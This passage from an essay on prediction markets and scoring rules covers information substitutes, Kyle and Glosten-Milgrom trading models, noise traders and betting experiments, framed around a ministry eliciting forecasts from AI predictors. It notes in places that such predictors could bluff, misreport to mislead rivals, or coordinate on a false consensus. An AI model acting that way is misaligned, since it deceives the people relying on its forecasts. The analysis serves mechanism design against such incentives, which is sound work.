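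*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) builds a general theory on this difference. Two pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less to somebody who has the other, like the drug documents, and complements if each is worth more, like the two coins. For predicting rain, a barometer reading and a cloudy sky are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because each alone is of little use for predicting rain, but together they show how humid the air is.

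Comparing whole signals is not enough to predict a trader's behaviour, because the trader can disclose part of a signal or a noisy version of it. Suppose both documents contain the same fact about one question, and each also contains half of a code that settles another. The whole documents might count as substitutes, but a trader could rush to disclose the shared fact and keep its half of the code for later. Signals are strong substitutes if learning B's signal always raises the expected score at least as much for somebody who has a partial version of A's signal as for somebody who has all of it. For strong complements, the inequality is reversed.

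When these inequalities are strict and traders can always infer the evidence behind an honest forecast, Chen and Waggoner prove two results:

- With strong substitutes, traders disclose everything as early as possible in every equilibrium, whatever the order of trading. If the signals are not strong substitutes, there is an order of trading for which no such equilibrium exists, under the standard requirement that traders act rationally after every possible move.
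- With strong complements, traders delay as long as possible in every equilibrium that meets the same requirement. Here too, if the signals are not strong complements, some order of trading rules out complete delay.

These results unify earlier findings about the logarithmic rule. In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen and colleagues showed that if signals are independent once the outcome is fixed, immediate honesty is the only equilibrium, even if trading goes on forever. The drug documents meet this condition. Another example is a batch of products made from either good or bad materials, where each buyer sees only whether their own item breaks.

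In the opposite case, signals are independent before the outcome is known and together determine it, like separate votes in an election. It is then not an equilibrium for traders to reveal their signals honestly and immediately. If trading never stops, no equilibrium reveals all their information within a finite number of trades. Traders may gain by bluffing, or betting against their own evidence to profit later from the mistakes this causes.

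Gao, Zhang and Chen show in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act* that, in this case, when the number of turns is fixed, a trader whose last turn comes after a rival's discloses nothing until that rival has finished. Gao and colleagues also cite a laboratory experiment by Jian and Sami, in which people behaved as the theory predicts when they knew the order of trading in advance.

The scoring rule matters as well as the evidence. Under the Brier score, a small lie in A's first turn pays if both signals are 90% reliable, because A recovers 1.40 times its cost in the last turn, as it does under zero-sum scoring. The logarithmic score weights a small error near a probability p in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)), so large swings around 50% count for less. If A's belief is a and the pooled forecast is q, the ratio of gain to cost becomes

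E[q(1 − q)] / (a(1 − a)).

Extra evidence reduces uncertainty on average, so this ratio is below 1 for any informative signal B might have. For two 90% signals, it is about 0.61. A ministry with this kind of evidence should therefore prefer the logarithmic rule if predictors have several turns.

Choosing another scoring rule does not always solve the problem. Chen and Waggoner found that no interesting kind of evidence is a substitute under every scoring rule, and that some evidence is not a substitute under any rule a sponsor could design.

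A sponsor can also reduce the reward for waiting. In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen and colleagues propose multiplying later payments by a discount factor. In the example with two heads, A would rather disclose at once than stay silent until the end if a payment in its last turn is worth less than about 62% of the same payment in its first. They prove that with discounting, the forecast approaches the pooled forecast exponentially, even for the evidence that otherwise encourages bluffing.

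### Can the forecast settle on the wrong number?

Kong and Schoenebeck found, as did Frongillo and colleagues, that when predictors' signals are substitutes, the group cannot settle on a false consensus, meaning a forecast that nobody wants to change even though their combined evidence would change it.

Under the logarithmic rule, once the forecast has settled, no trader expects to gain by adding its own signal. If the signals are substitutes, all of them together can add no more than the sum of what each would add alone. That sum is zero, so nothing remains to disclose. If they are complements, each signal may add nothing alone while the combination adds a lot.

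| Question | First signal earns | Second signal earns | Result with logarithmic payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the regulator approve the drug? | 0.193 | 0.127 | Immediate disclosure |
| Do both coins show heads? | 0.216 | 0.347 | Late disclosure |
| Do the coins match? | 0 | 0.693 | Possibly no disclosure |

### Markets that never observe the outcome

All these payments depend on the outcome, which may be decades away or impossible to verify. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) bases payments on the last forecast in the market instead.

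Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and report once. The market has a fixed chance of closing after each report, so nobody knows who will be last. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone else receives the improvement in logarithmic score over the previous forecast, averaged over the two outcomes using the final forecast as the probability. If A moves the forecast from 50% to 80% and the final forecast is 99%, A receives 0.99 × 0.470 − 0.01 × 0.916 = 0.456.

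The final forecast can substitute for the true outcome because the last forecaster has seen more evidence. If everyone else is honest and A's report has little effect on the final forecast, A expects that forecast to equal A's own probability on average. A's best report is then the same as if the outcome determined the payment.

A might mislead the later forecasters and pull the final forecast towards its lie. But if enough independent evidence comes in after A's report, the final forecast will be close to 0 or 1, and the lie will hardly move it. Forecasters near the end receive a flat fee because too little evidence comes in after them.

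Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under these assumptions:

- The forecasters share a prior, are rational and risk-neutral, and all of this is common knowledge.
- Their signals are independent given the true answer, and different signals lead to different beliefs.
- The market can draw on a large enough pool of informed forecasters.

The sponsor pays the flat fees plus an amount for the improvement from the opening forecast to the last scored report. If the opening forecast is 50%, that amount is at most b ln 2. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but so is everyone repeating the opening forecast, because nobody then gains by moving it. In that case, the sponsor pays only the flat fees.

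Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, drop the assumption that forecasters know what kinds of evidence the others have. In their example, exactly one of three hypotheses is true, and each starts at one third. One expert has ruled out the second hypothesis and another has ruled out the third, so both put the first at 50%. Their combined evidence proves the first hypothesis, but if each assumes that the other ruled out the same one, they stay at 50%. If they consider every degree of overlap equally likely, they reach about 69%.

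Their proposal, posted in January 2026, combines a play-money market with a chat. Everyone starts with the same amount of play money. At the end, a random draw decides which side wins, and each side's chance of winning equals its final price. The sponsor then gives out real rewards in proportion to the play money each participant holds.

A share is therefore worth the final price on average. A trader with strong evidence can buy shares at a low price, post the evidence in the chat and gain when the others raise the price. Osipov and Osipov argue that participants can reach an equilibrium in which they share their evidence and trade as if the truth would settle the market. The sponsor would then get the evidence as well as a number.

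In one cited experiment, participants had to work out the order in which three genes activate each other. When they could learn about each other's evidence only from prices, the market failed to pool that evidence in half the cases. When all the evidence was public, the final price closely matched the correct probability every time.

The design still requires participants to draw the same conclusion from public evidence. They must also be able to check what others post, because a trader who has bought shares gains from any message that raises the price, true or false.

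How much the sponsor pays depends on who takes the other side of the trades. If participants trade only with each other, the total play money is fixed, and so is the sponsor's payment. But their trades are then zero-sum, so a participant without evidence would do better to keep the starting balance than to trade with someone who has evidence. An automated market maker that can lose play money would remove this problem, but the sponsor would then cover its losses by paying larger rewards.

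## Can noise traders take the place of a subsidy?

Noise traders trade for reasons unrelated to information and lose on average to traders who have it. Their losses can reward informed traders just as a sponsor's money can. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, notes that classic models of insider trading need noise traders to keep the market from failing and to hide informed traders' trades, but a subsidised prediction market doesn't need them for either purpose.

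### Why a price cannot reveal everything

Suppose it costs money to read the trial report, and the price of a bet on approval always reflects the report's findings. Traders can then learn those findings from the price for free, so nobody pays to read the report. But if nobody reads it, the price doesn't reflect its findings, and a trader who did read it could make a profit. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models this paradox.

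In their model, the return on a risky asset is the sum of two random parts. A trader can observe the first part by paying a cost c, and nobody can observe the second part in advance. Traders who don't pay try to infer the first part from the price. But the supply of the asset also varies at random, and because of this noise, a high price may mean good news or just a small supply.

Traders buy information until those who have paid are no better off than those who have not. Let a measure how much traders dislike risk, and let n be the variance of the first part divided by the variance of the second. Let ρ² be the squared correlation between the price and the first part, which is 1 if the price reveals that part completely. If some traders pay and others do not, then in equilibrium

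1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n.

The left side is the share of the purchasable information that the price leaves out. If n is 1 and a × c is 0.05, the price leaves out about 10.5%. Doubling the cost raises this to about 22%. Once a × c reaches about 0.35, nobody buys the information and the price reveals none of it.

The amount of noise does not appear in the equation. Doubling the standard deviation of the supply also doubles the share of traders who pay for information, and the two effects cancel. As the noise shrinks towards zero, the share of informed traders and the amount of trade do too. With no noise, there is no equilibrium if the information is cheap enough to be worth buying when nobody else has it.

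A predictor under zero-sum scoring faces the same problem if its rival always copies it.

### One auction with an insider

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) calculates how much a single insider gains from noise trading. Suppose an asset's value v is normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and only the insider knows v. Noise traders place a random order u, also normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. The insider chooses an order x without seeing u. Positive orders are purchases and negative ones are sales.

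Market makers see only the total, x + u. Competition forces them to set the price equal to the asset's expected value given that total. Kyle finds the equilibrium as follows.

1. Suppose each unit of the total order raises the price by λ, so the price is 50 + λ(x + u).
2. Noise orders average zero, so the insider expects a profit of (v − 50 − λx)x. This is highest when x = (v − 50)/(2λ). The insider stops halfway to the point where the price would reach v, because each extra unit makes all the others more expensive.
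3. Write the insider's order as β(v − 50), so that β = 1/(2λ). The market makers' best estimate of v is then a straight line in the total order, with slope λ = β × 10² / (β² × 10² + 100²).
4. The two equations for λ and β have one solution with a positive price impact: β = 100/10 = 10 and λ = 10/(2 × 100) = 0.05.

If the asset is worth 60, the insider buys 100 units. The price averages 55, so the insider expects to gain 5 on each unit, or 500 in total. The actual profit depends on the noise traders. If they sell 100 units at the same time, the orders cancel, the price stays at 50 and the insider makes 1,000. If they buy 100 units, the price rises to 60 and the insider makes nothing. The insider's average profit over all possible values of the asset is also 500.

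The insider's orders have the same standard deviation as the noise, so half the variance of the total order comes from information. After seeing the total, the market makers' uncertainty about v falls from a variance of 100 to 50. Doubling the noise gives these results:

| | Noise of 100 | Noise of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Insider's order per point of difference from 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Price impact of one unit | 0.05 | 0.025 |
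| Insider's expected profit | 500 | 1,000 |
| Share of the variance revealed | 50% | 50% |

When noise trading doubles, the insider trades twice as much, so the price is as informative as before. Kyle points out that this would not hold for a risk-averse insider.

### Many auctions, or many insiders

If there are many auctions before the asset's value becomes public, the insider spreads trades across them, as in De Meyer's trading game. In the limit of continuous trading, if the total noise over the whole period still has a standard deviation of 100, the unrevealed variance falls linearly from 100 to zero. Half of the information has therefore been revealed midway through trading, and all of it by the end. The insider's expected profit is 1,000, double the profit from a single auction.

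The price impact stays constant at 0.1. If the insider expected it to fall, they could push the price the wrong way first and reverse the trades later, when trading moves the price less, making an unlimited profit. If they expected it to rise, they would trade on all their information at once.

Noise traders cause nearly all of the price's movement from moment to moment, but the insider determines where the price ends up. The insider's orders keep pushing it towards v, while the noise orders are unrelated to each other.

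Competition between insiders brings information out faster. If several insiders all know v, the algebra of the single auction shows that two of them reveal two thirds of the variance and three reveal three quarters. Two insiders expect to earn about 236 each, less in total than one would earn alone. AI predictors, however, are more likely to hold different pieces of evidence. *Strategic Trading in Informationally Complex Environments* (Lambert, Ostrovsky and Panov, 2014) extends the single auction to traders whose signals are related in almost any way, and proves that exactly one linear equilibrium always exists.

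Even with noise traders, a market cannot draw out private information on every question. Galanis notes that Ostrovsky's separability condition applies to Kyle's model as well as to subsidised markets. In the matching-coins example, suppose noise orders push the price of a claim on a match to 60 cents. Either trader would sell until the price returned to 50 cents, whichever side their coin showed, so their trades would not reveal what they had seen.

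### When insiders drive other traders away

Noise traders may stop trading if it becomes too expensive. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) studies a dealer who posts a price for buying one share (the bid) and a higher price for selling one (the ask). Customers arrive one at a time, and the dealer cannot tell which of them are informed. The dealer loses money to the informed customers and has to recover it from the rest through the gap between the two prices (the spread).

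In their example, a share is worth either 1 or 11. Suppose the two values are equally likely, and a fraction α of customers know which is correct. The others buy or sell at random, whatever the price. To break even on average, a dealer sets an ask of 6 + 5α and a bid of 6 − 5α. If 20% of customers know the value, the ask is 7 and the bid is 5. A purchase raises the probability of the higher value from 50% to 60%, which makes the share worth 7 on average, so the dealer does not regret selling at that price.

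Insiders widen the spread at first, but they also reveal the value sooner. The dealer's probability of the true value passes 95% after an average of 150 trades with 10% insiders and 40 trades with 20%.

Now suppose the uninformed customers will not pay more than 8 or accept less than 4. If more than 40% of customers are insiders, the break-even ask is above 8 and the break-even bid is below 4, so the uninformed customers leave. The dealer cannot break even by trading with insiders alone, and the market closes. It stays closed until the insiders' information comes out some other way, because there is no trading to reveal it.

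Glosten and Milgrom suggest that everyone could be better off if the dealer accepted losses on some trades and recovered them on others. In a subsidised market, the sponsor covers such losses.

### Who pays and who informs

Trading among all the participants is still zero-sum, so the informed side can gain as a group only because the noise traders lose money. In Kyle's single auction, the insider expects to gain 500, the market makers expect to break even, and the noise traders expect to lose 500. Each unit of the noise traders' order moves the price against them by 0.05, so their average loss is 0.05 × 100² = 500.

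This is consistent with Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem, because someone who cared only about expected profit would not trade as noise traders do. Glosten and Milgrom suggest that noise traders might need cash because they lost a job, for example. They note that without such differences in need, the theorem implies a spread wide enough to stop all trade.

A noise trader can be someone trying to distort the price. In *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, Hanson and Oprea (2009) add to a model like Kyle's a manipulator who wants the price to be close to a target that the other traders do not know. The average target has no effect on prices. Greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average, because it makes informed trading more profitable and so gives more traders a reason to become informed.

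In Kyle's auction, more noise can make the price more informative by attracting more insiders. If learning the asset's value v costs each insider 220, noise with a standard deviation of 100 supports two insiders, whose trades reveal two thirds of the variance in v. Noise with a standard deviation of 200 supports three, whose trades reveal three quarters. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, extra noise also attracts informed traders, but the price does not become more informative. Those traders are risk-averse and do not increase their orders enough to keep up with the noise, so the new entrants only make up for the information that the noise hides.

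Noise improves a price only if informed traders respond to it, and the evidence on manipulation is mixed. The blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* reports that laboratory and field experiments confirm that manipulators do not reduce accuracy. In other laboratory markets, though, determined, well-funded manipulators misled people who relied on the prices. Galanis cites a field experiment by Rasooly and Rozzi, who randomly shocked prices in 817 prediction markets and found that the effect persisted after 60 days.

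In real prediction markets, a small minority of traders seems to supply most of the information. Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues (2022), in *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets*, analysed 152 markets on the forecasting platform Almanis. Kyle's model predicts that an informed trader will keep pushing the price back towards their own estimate. Because the researchers could not observe what traders knew, they tested whether each trader's new trades reversed the price movements since that trader's last trade.

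On average, 7.3% of the traders in a market showed this pattern. Their trades made prices better at separating events that happened from events that did not. The other traders' larger trades made prices worse, as noise would. Markets with at least two of the identified traders were more accurate than markets with one or none. The published version of the study (2024) adds that the identified traders' average profits exceeded a theoretical minimum for informed traders, while the others' did not.

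The 7.3% figure probably understates the number of informed traders, because the test requires at least three trades. Among traders who made that many, the median share of informed traders per market was a third. Traders' roles also varied between markets. The trader who showed the informed pattern most often did so in 64 markets but traded like the uninformed majority in 42 others. Almanis used a subsidised market scoring rule, so informed traders could profit from the sponsor as well as from noise traders.

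A later study of Polymarket, where users trade with each other, supports the same conclusion. ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket* reports that researchers from London Business School and Yale examined 1.7 million accounts and about $13.8 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. They classed only 3.14% of users as skilled winners and attributed the platform's accuracy to an informed minority. The skilled winners and market makers together took more than 30% of all profits.

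### A deliberately weak predictor

In an evaluation of AI predictors, the principal could create noise by including a weak or randomised model on purpose. Suppose A and B have each read one document, as before, and the ministry adds a third predictor, N, that knows nothing. If forecasts are sealed, each predictor's expected zero-sum score depends on what N reports:

| What N reports | N's expected Brier penalty | A's and B's expected score (each) | N's expected score |
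|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | +0.045 | −0.09 |
| 20% or 80% at random | 0.34 | +0.09 | −0.18 |
| 0% or 100% at random | 0.50 | +0.17 | −0.34 |

Without N, A and B would each expect a score of zero. With N, both gain, although all the scores still add up to zero.

When forecasts are sealed, N changes only the incentive to take part. It does not make A or B more honest, because honesty is already their best strategy. It also does not increase the reward for gathering evidence, since reading the trial report improves A's own score by 0.09 on average whatever the others report.

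In the earlier example, four predictors whose signals were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time dropped out one after another. Adding a predictor that always reports 50% keeps the best two. Adding one that reports 0% or 100% at random instead keeps the best three, and the 60% predictor's expected score is exactly zero, so it loses nothing on average by staying.

The ministry could achieve the same result without the added randomness by paying each predictor a fixed fee for taking part. If scores convert into money, the ministry must cover N's losses, so N is a subsidy in another form. If the scores are only numbers used to compare or train models, nobody has to pay. Either way, the ministry knows which forecast is noise and can leave it out of the pooled forecast, whereas noise orders in a financial market affect the price that everyone sees.

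Adding N helps more when B can see A's forecast before answering. With only two predictors, if B has no evidence and copies A's forecast, A gains nothing by revealing its own evidence. If N joins and always reports 50%, A's score is half of its advantage over N. An honest forecast then earns A 0.045 points on average, while a report of 50% earns nothing. Honesty is now strictly best for A, and A can recover a small fee for reading the trial report. This works only if N does not also copy A, so the ministry has to hide A's forecast from N.

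Adding noise predictors also means that A gains less by misleading a rival, B, that has evidence of its own, because B's mistakes get less weight in the average subtracted from A's score. With one noise predictor, A gains from a lie only if it lowers B's score, before any subtraction, by more than twice as much as it lowers A's, and with two, by more than three times as much.

In the drug example, A loses 0.04 points by claiming 100% instead of 80%, and B loses about 0.082 if B believes the claim. One noise predictor is not quite enough to make this lie unprofitable, but two are. If both signals are 90% reliable, A loses 0.01 by claiming 100% and B loses about 0.045, so the ministry needs four noise predictors.

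The ministry can also use N to hide A's forecast from B, as noise traders hide the insider's trades in Kyle's model. Suppose B has no evidence and sees both forecasts unlabelled. N reports 80% or 20% at random, and A honestly reports one of the same two numbers. If the forecasts agree, B knows what A reported, but if they differ, B learns nothing and stays at 50%. Removing the labels raises A's expected gain from 0.09 points to about 0.11. The ministry still knows which forecast is A's.

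A noise predictor also creates new problems. When A and B disagree, they can now gain at N's expense by coordinating on a false consensus, as Chun and Shachter's result implies. With N present, A and B both gain from making the outcome easier to predict, because that widens their lead over an ignorant rival. This is dangerous if their forecasts determine which action is taken.

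## Do errors and differing priors keep information flowing?

Noise traders accept losses because they want something other than profit. People who want a profit also bet against each other far more often than Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem predicts. They may start from different priors, overlook what they could learn from a rival's willingness to bet, or lack the computing power to find their best strategy. Any of these can lead to bets, but not all of those bets reveal private signals.

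### Different priors produce bets on opinions

Suppose that before reading anything, A puts the chance of approval at 70% and B puts it at 30%. A expects a Brier penalty of 0.21 for itself and 0.37 for B, so it expects to gain 0.16 points under zero-sum scoring. B expects to gain the same amount. Learning the other's forecast does not change either expectation, because each attributes the gap to the other's prior rather than to evidence.

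If each predictor instead has a weak document that points the right way 60% of the time, A's forecast rises to 78% when its document is encouraging and falls to 61% when it is discouraging. B's forecast becomes 39% or 22% in the same cases. At even odds, A therefore backs approval and B backs rejection whatever the documents contain. They would do so even after reading both, since two discouraging documents still leave A at 51%. Someone who saw only the bet would learn that A was more optimistic than B, but would learn nothing about either document.

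Gagnon-Bartsch shows in *Disagreement, Information, and Trade* that this pattern holds generally in zero-sum settings where traders can write detailed contracts. The direction of trade depends on the direction of the traders' disagreement, not of their private information. If two traders swapped their information, both could still expect to gain from a trade in the same direction, but they would never both accept a trade in the opposite direction, provided they take full advantage of their disagreement.

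A forecast reveals more than a bet does, because A's forecast still depends on what its document says. But the ministry can tell from the forecast whether the news is good or bad only if it knows A's prior. A forecast of 61% could come from an optimist with bad news, and one of 60% from a neutral predictor with good news. The ministry could solve this by asking A for a forecast before and after it reads the document. Good news would raise the optimist's odds from 2.33 to 3.5, and the ratio of 1.5 measures the strength of the evidence independently of A's prior.

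This works only if everyone agrees on what a document means. Morris (1994), in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information*, works out which beliefs are necessary and sufficient for no-trade results when priors differ, and the answer depends on the trading environment. Disagreement about what news means is especially troublesome because each piece of news can create a new reason to trade, even if everybody sees it.

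Harrison and Kreps showed in 1978 that such disagreement can also push a price above everyone's valuation. Suppose a claim pays one dollar if the regulator approves the drug, and a public review will come out halfway through the year. Everyone thinks the review is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. Some investors put the chance of approval at 80% after a favourable review and 20% after an unfavourable one. The others think the review is meaningless and put the chance at 50% either way. Investors in either group would value the claim at 50 cents if they had to hold it until the ruling.

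If investors can resell the claim, whichever group is more optimistic after the review will end up holding it. It will be worth 80 cents to the first group after a favourable review and 50 cents to the second group after an unfavourable one. Today's price is therefore 65 cents, as long as investors cannot sell claims they do not own and each group has enough money to bid up the price. No investor has private information, and none believes the probability of approval is 65%.

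### Where the chain of inference stops

Bets can, however, carry private signals when predictors neglect what others know. Suppose A and B both start at 50%, and each ignores the possibility that the other has evidence. Whoever has the encouraging document backs approval, so if they swapped documents they would also swap sides. Gagnon-Bartsch notes that such neglect can explain trading patterns that differing priors cannot.

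*Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2008) reports an experiment with a game that shows how much reasoning it takes to avoid them. The game has four equally likely states, A, B, C and D. Player 1 learns only whether the state is in {A,B} or {C,D}, and Player 2 learns only whether it is in {A}, {B,C} or {D}. A bet goes ahead only if both players accept it. Otherwise, each player gets an alternative worth 36 points on average. The table gives the gains and losses from the bet relative to that alternative.

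| State | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | +31 | −33 |
| B | −29 | +27 |
| C | +19 | −21 |
| D | −17 | +15 |

If the players ignore each other's reasoning, the bet looks attractive in almost every case. Player 1 expects to gain 1 point in either of its cells, and player 2 expects to gain 3 in {B,C}. But a chain of reasoning similar to the one that ruled out Milgrom and Stokey's bet rules out this one too.

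1. Player 2 refuses in state A because the loss is certain.
2. Player 1 should therefore refuse in {A,B}, because player 2 will accept only if the state is B.
3. Player 2 should then refuse in {B,C}, because player 1 will accept only if the state is C.
4. Player 1 should then refuse in {C,D}, because player 2 will accept only if the state is D.

Level-k models assume that people follow such a chain for a limited number of steps. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level 1, and so on. At every level above 0, player 2 refuses in A and accepts in D. The other choices are these:

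| Level | Player 1 in {A,B} | Player 2 in {B,C} | Player 1 in {C,D} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bets | Bets | Bets |
| 2 | Refuses | Bets | Bets |
| 3 | Refuses | Refuses | Bets |
| 4 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

Only a player who reaches level 4 behaves as the theorem predicts in every cell. A level-3 player 1 who sees {C,D} knows that some opponents refuse bad bets, but still expects the opponent to accept in {B,C}, and so fails to see that acceptance points to D.

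Eyster and Rabin's cursed equilibrium (2005) describes the same neglect without levels. A cursed player correctly predicts how often others will accept but underestimates how much their acceptance depends on what they know. The size of this mistake is a number χ that runs from 0, where the player draws every correct inference, to 1, where the player treats acceptance as unrelated to the others' information.

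Fully cursed players bet in every cell of this game except {A}. Suppose instead that neglect is partial, and that player 2 refuses in A and accepts in B. Player 1 in {A,B} then thinks acceptance has probability χ/2 in state A and 1 − χ/2 in state B. The bet looks worthwhile only if 31 × χ/2 exceeds 29 × (1 − χ/2), which requires χ to be above 29/30. The same calculation for player 2 in {B,C} gives a threshold of 7/8. If everyone's χ is below 7/8, each refusal leads to the next and no bet is completed, so moderate neglect shared by everyone is not enough to produce betting in this game.

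### How often people bet

Rogers and colleagues ran the game in 2004 with 74 students at Caltech and UCLA. Each student played 25 rounds against randomly chosen, anonymous opponents, for a total of 1,850 decisions. A point was worth one cent. The alternative to betting was another game with an uncertain payoff, so that students who enjoyed gambling would have no special reason to bet.

The last column of the following table shows the average effect of accepting instead of refusing, given how often opponents accepted.

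| What the player knew | Share who accepted | Average gain or loss, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2, {A} | 5.5% | −9.4 |
| Player 1, {A,B} | 28.5% | −5.6 |
| Player 1, {C,D} | 41.2% | −4.0 |
| Player 2, {B,C} | 44.7% | −0.5 |
| Player 2, {D} | 96.7% | +6.2 |

At these rates, about 18% of pairs complete a bet. People nearly always avoided the obvious loss in A and took the obvious gain in D. They bet most often where the mistake lost them little or took several steps to recognise.

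Limited levels of reasoning explain the first row and the last, but a model based on them predicted too little betting in {A,B} and too much in {C,D}. Another model assumes that people anticipate others' behaviour correctly but choose noisily, making a mistake less often when it would lose them more. That model predicted too many mistakes where the right choice was obvious, including 12.9% betting in A. The best fit came from a combined model in which people choose noisily and underestimate how carefully others choose.

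Players improved only slowly with practice. When Rogers and colleagues let the average number of reasoning steps change over time, it started at 2.5 and rose by 0.017 per round, or about one step every 60 rounds.

Rogers and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with the same game, one by Sonsino, Erev and Gilat and one by Søvik. In both, people kept betting even after many rounds. In the early rounds of the Sonsino experiment, about 20% of players accepted a bet they were certain to lose, and about 20% refused one they were certain to win. The stakes were tiny, roughly 2.4 US cents per decision. The better results in the 2004 experiment may partly reflect its higher stakes and redesigned alternative to betting. One Sonsino treatment offered a small fixed payment for refusing, but it did not reduce betting.

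Carrillo and Palfrey also studied trades that should not happen in theory, using buyers and sellers who each knew part of what determined an asset's value. Their laboratory subjects still traded, and how often depended on who knew what and on the bargaining rules.

Limited reasoning may not be the whole explanation. *On loss aversion, level-1 reasoning, and betting* (Erev, Gilat-Yihyie and colleagues) reports frequent betting in games where the players lose as a group. People bet even when a model with limited reasoning and a strong dislike of losses predicts that they will refuse.

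### Errors create trades and make them harder to read

Two perfectly rational players would never complete a bet in the four-state game, so an onlooker who saw only completed bets would learn nothing. The students' errors lead to completed bets that an onlooker can learn from. If both students accept, an onlooker who knows the acceptance rates in the table can raise the probability of state D from 25% to 55% and lower that of state A to 2%.

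The same errors also make each individual answer less informative. If player 2 never made a mistake, accepting would prove that the state was D. At the observed rates, it makes D only about 50% likely, because many players also accept in {B,C}. An onlooker who assumed perfect rationality would be certain of D whenever player 2 accepted, and would be wrong about half the time.

Player 1 has the same difficulty. In {C,D}, player 2's acceptance should raise player 1's probability of D from 50% to 68%, and at 68% player 1 loses an average of 5.6 points on a completed bet. If player 1 ignores this inference, it keeps the probability at 50% and expects to win 1 point. Player 1 therefore bets because it fails to learn from player 2, so the players can trade without pooling what they know.

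How much this matters for the ministry depends on who combines the forecasts. Suppose A and B both have encouraging documents in the original drug example. B sees A's forecast of 80% but ignores it and also reports 80%. The ministry need not lose any information, because it can combine the two reports itself and reach 94.1%. B's mistake also leaves A with no reason to lie, since no lie could affect B's forecast.

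The ministry could guess wrongly about whether B used A's forecast. If B used it and reported 94.1%, but the ministry treated the two reports as independent, it would count A's document twice and arrive at 98.5%. If B ignored A's forecast but the ministry assumed B had used it, the ministry would take B's 80% as the pooled forecast and leave out the evidence in A's document.

Limited reasoning can also keep people from voluntarily disclosing documents. In Milgrom's example, the buyer has to treat missing data as bad news, and the salesman has to expect this. *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2025) connects the theory of full disclosure with how many steps of such reasoning people take.

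### When laboratory markets pool signals

A market gives people many chances to learn from each other's trades, and this sometimes makes up for individual mistakes. In 1988, Plott and Sunder published experiments with three possible states, only one of which was true. They told some traders that one of the false states was false and told the rest about the other, so the traders could identify the true state only by combining their information.

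Prices failed to pool this information when there was only one security and it paid different traders different amounts in the same state. A high bid could mean that the bidder had good news or just that they would receive a larger payment. Markets did much better when everyone received the same payments, or when traders could buy a separate security for each state. Both changes made it easier to infer a trader's evidence from their trades.

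Page and Siemroth (2021) measured how much information reaches prices in a much larger collection of laboratory data, covering 664 markets. Prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of the private information. Active trading is therefore poor evidence that a market has pooled what its participants know. However, these results concern people trading with each other. A predictor that must submit a sealed forecast has less to do, because it has to interpret only its own evidence.

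### Does limited computing power create trade?

Misreading rivals is one form of bounded rationality. *Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) studies another, limited computing power, in two players with the same beliefs.

In their model, each player commits in advance to an endless sequence of moves. A machine with finite memory must eventually repeat itself, so the sequence is an opening followed by a block that repeats forever. The length of the block measures the player's computing power. The players care only about their long-run average payoff, so the opening does not matter.

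Li and Deng illustrate the model with matching pennies, where player 1 wins a round if the two coins match and player 2 wins if they don't. Suppose player 1 repeats the block heads–tails and player 2 repeats heads–tails–tails. Over six rounds, each move in one block meets each move in the other exactly once, so player 1 in effect faces a coin that lands tails two thirds of the time. Player 1 wins half the rounds but could win two thirds by always playing tails, a gain of 1/6. With longer blocks, players can imitate a fair coin more closely, and the possible gain shrinks towards zero.

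If both blocks have the same length, their moves line up the same way each time. One player wins no more than half the rounds and could gain at least 1/2 by switching to a block that wins every round. Lengthening both blocks equally does not change this.

The main theorem is about two players whose power grows without limit while the relative difference between them shrinks to zero. They can approach an equilibrium in every finite two-player game if and only if, from some point on, their block lengths always differ. Li and Deng equate equilibrium with no trade and treat continuing adjustment as a kind of trade. On that reading, identical AI agents may trade while slightly different ones do not.

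The result depends on the rule that players must use all their power. If they may choose shorter blocks, one player in matching pennies can always gain at least 1/3 by switching strategies, whatever the maximum block lengths, so no equilibrium exists even when the players differ in power.

This theorem is about instability, and its setting differs greatly from the trade that Milgrom and Stokey had in mind. The players have no private signals to disclose. They commit to their sequences in advance and do not learn from what they see. Their failure to reach equilibrium also does not mean that they have agreed on an exchange. Sealed zero-sum scoring avoids this instability anyway, because an honest forecast is best whatever the rival does. A player of any power can repeat the same best move forever, so no cycle of outguessing begins.

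### Agreement without a common prior

Aumann's successors studied exchanges in which predictors must know a shared prior and update on it perfectly. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces both requirements with a test that a learning algorithm can pass.

Collina and colleagues study a model and a human who face a new case each day and see different evidence about it. The two take turns announcing forecasts until their forecasts are close enough, and then both learn the outcome. The test, called conversation calibration, applies to each round separately. For example, on the days when the human said 50% in one round and the model replied 80% in the next, the event has to happen 80% of the time. The human has to meet the same condition when replying to the model. Neither has to account for the whole history of the conversation.

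This condition is enough to make disagreement useful. On the days in the example, the human's forecast of 50% has an average Brier penalty of 0.25, while the model's reply averages 0.16. The 0.09 difference is the square of the 30-point gap between the forecasts. In general, each reply lowers the average penalty by the average squared gap, so large gaps cannot persist, much as in Aaronson's proof.

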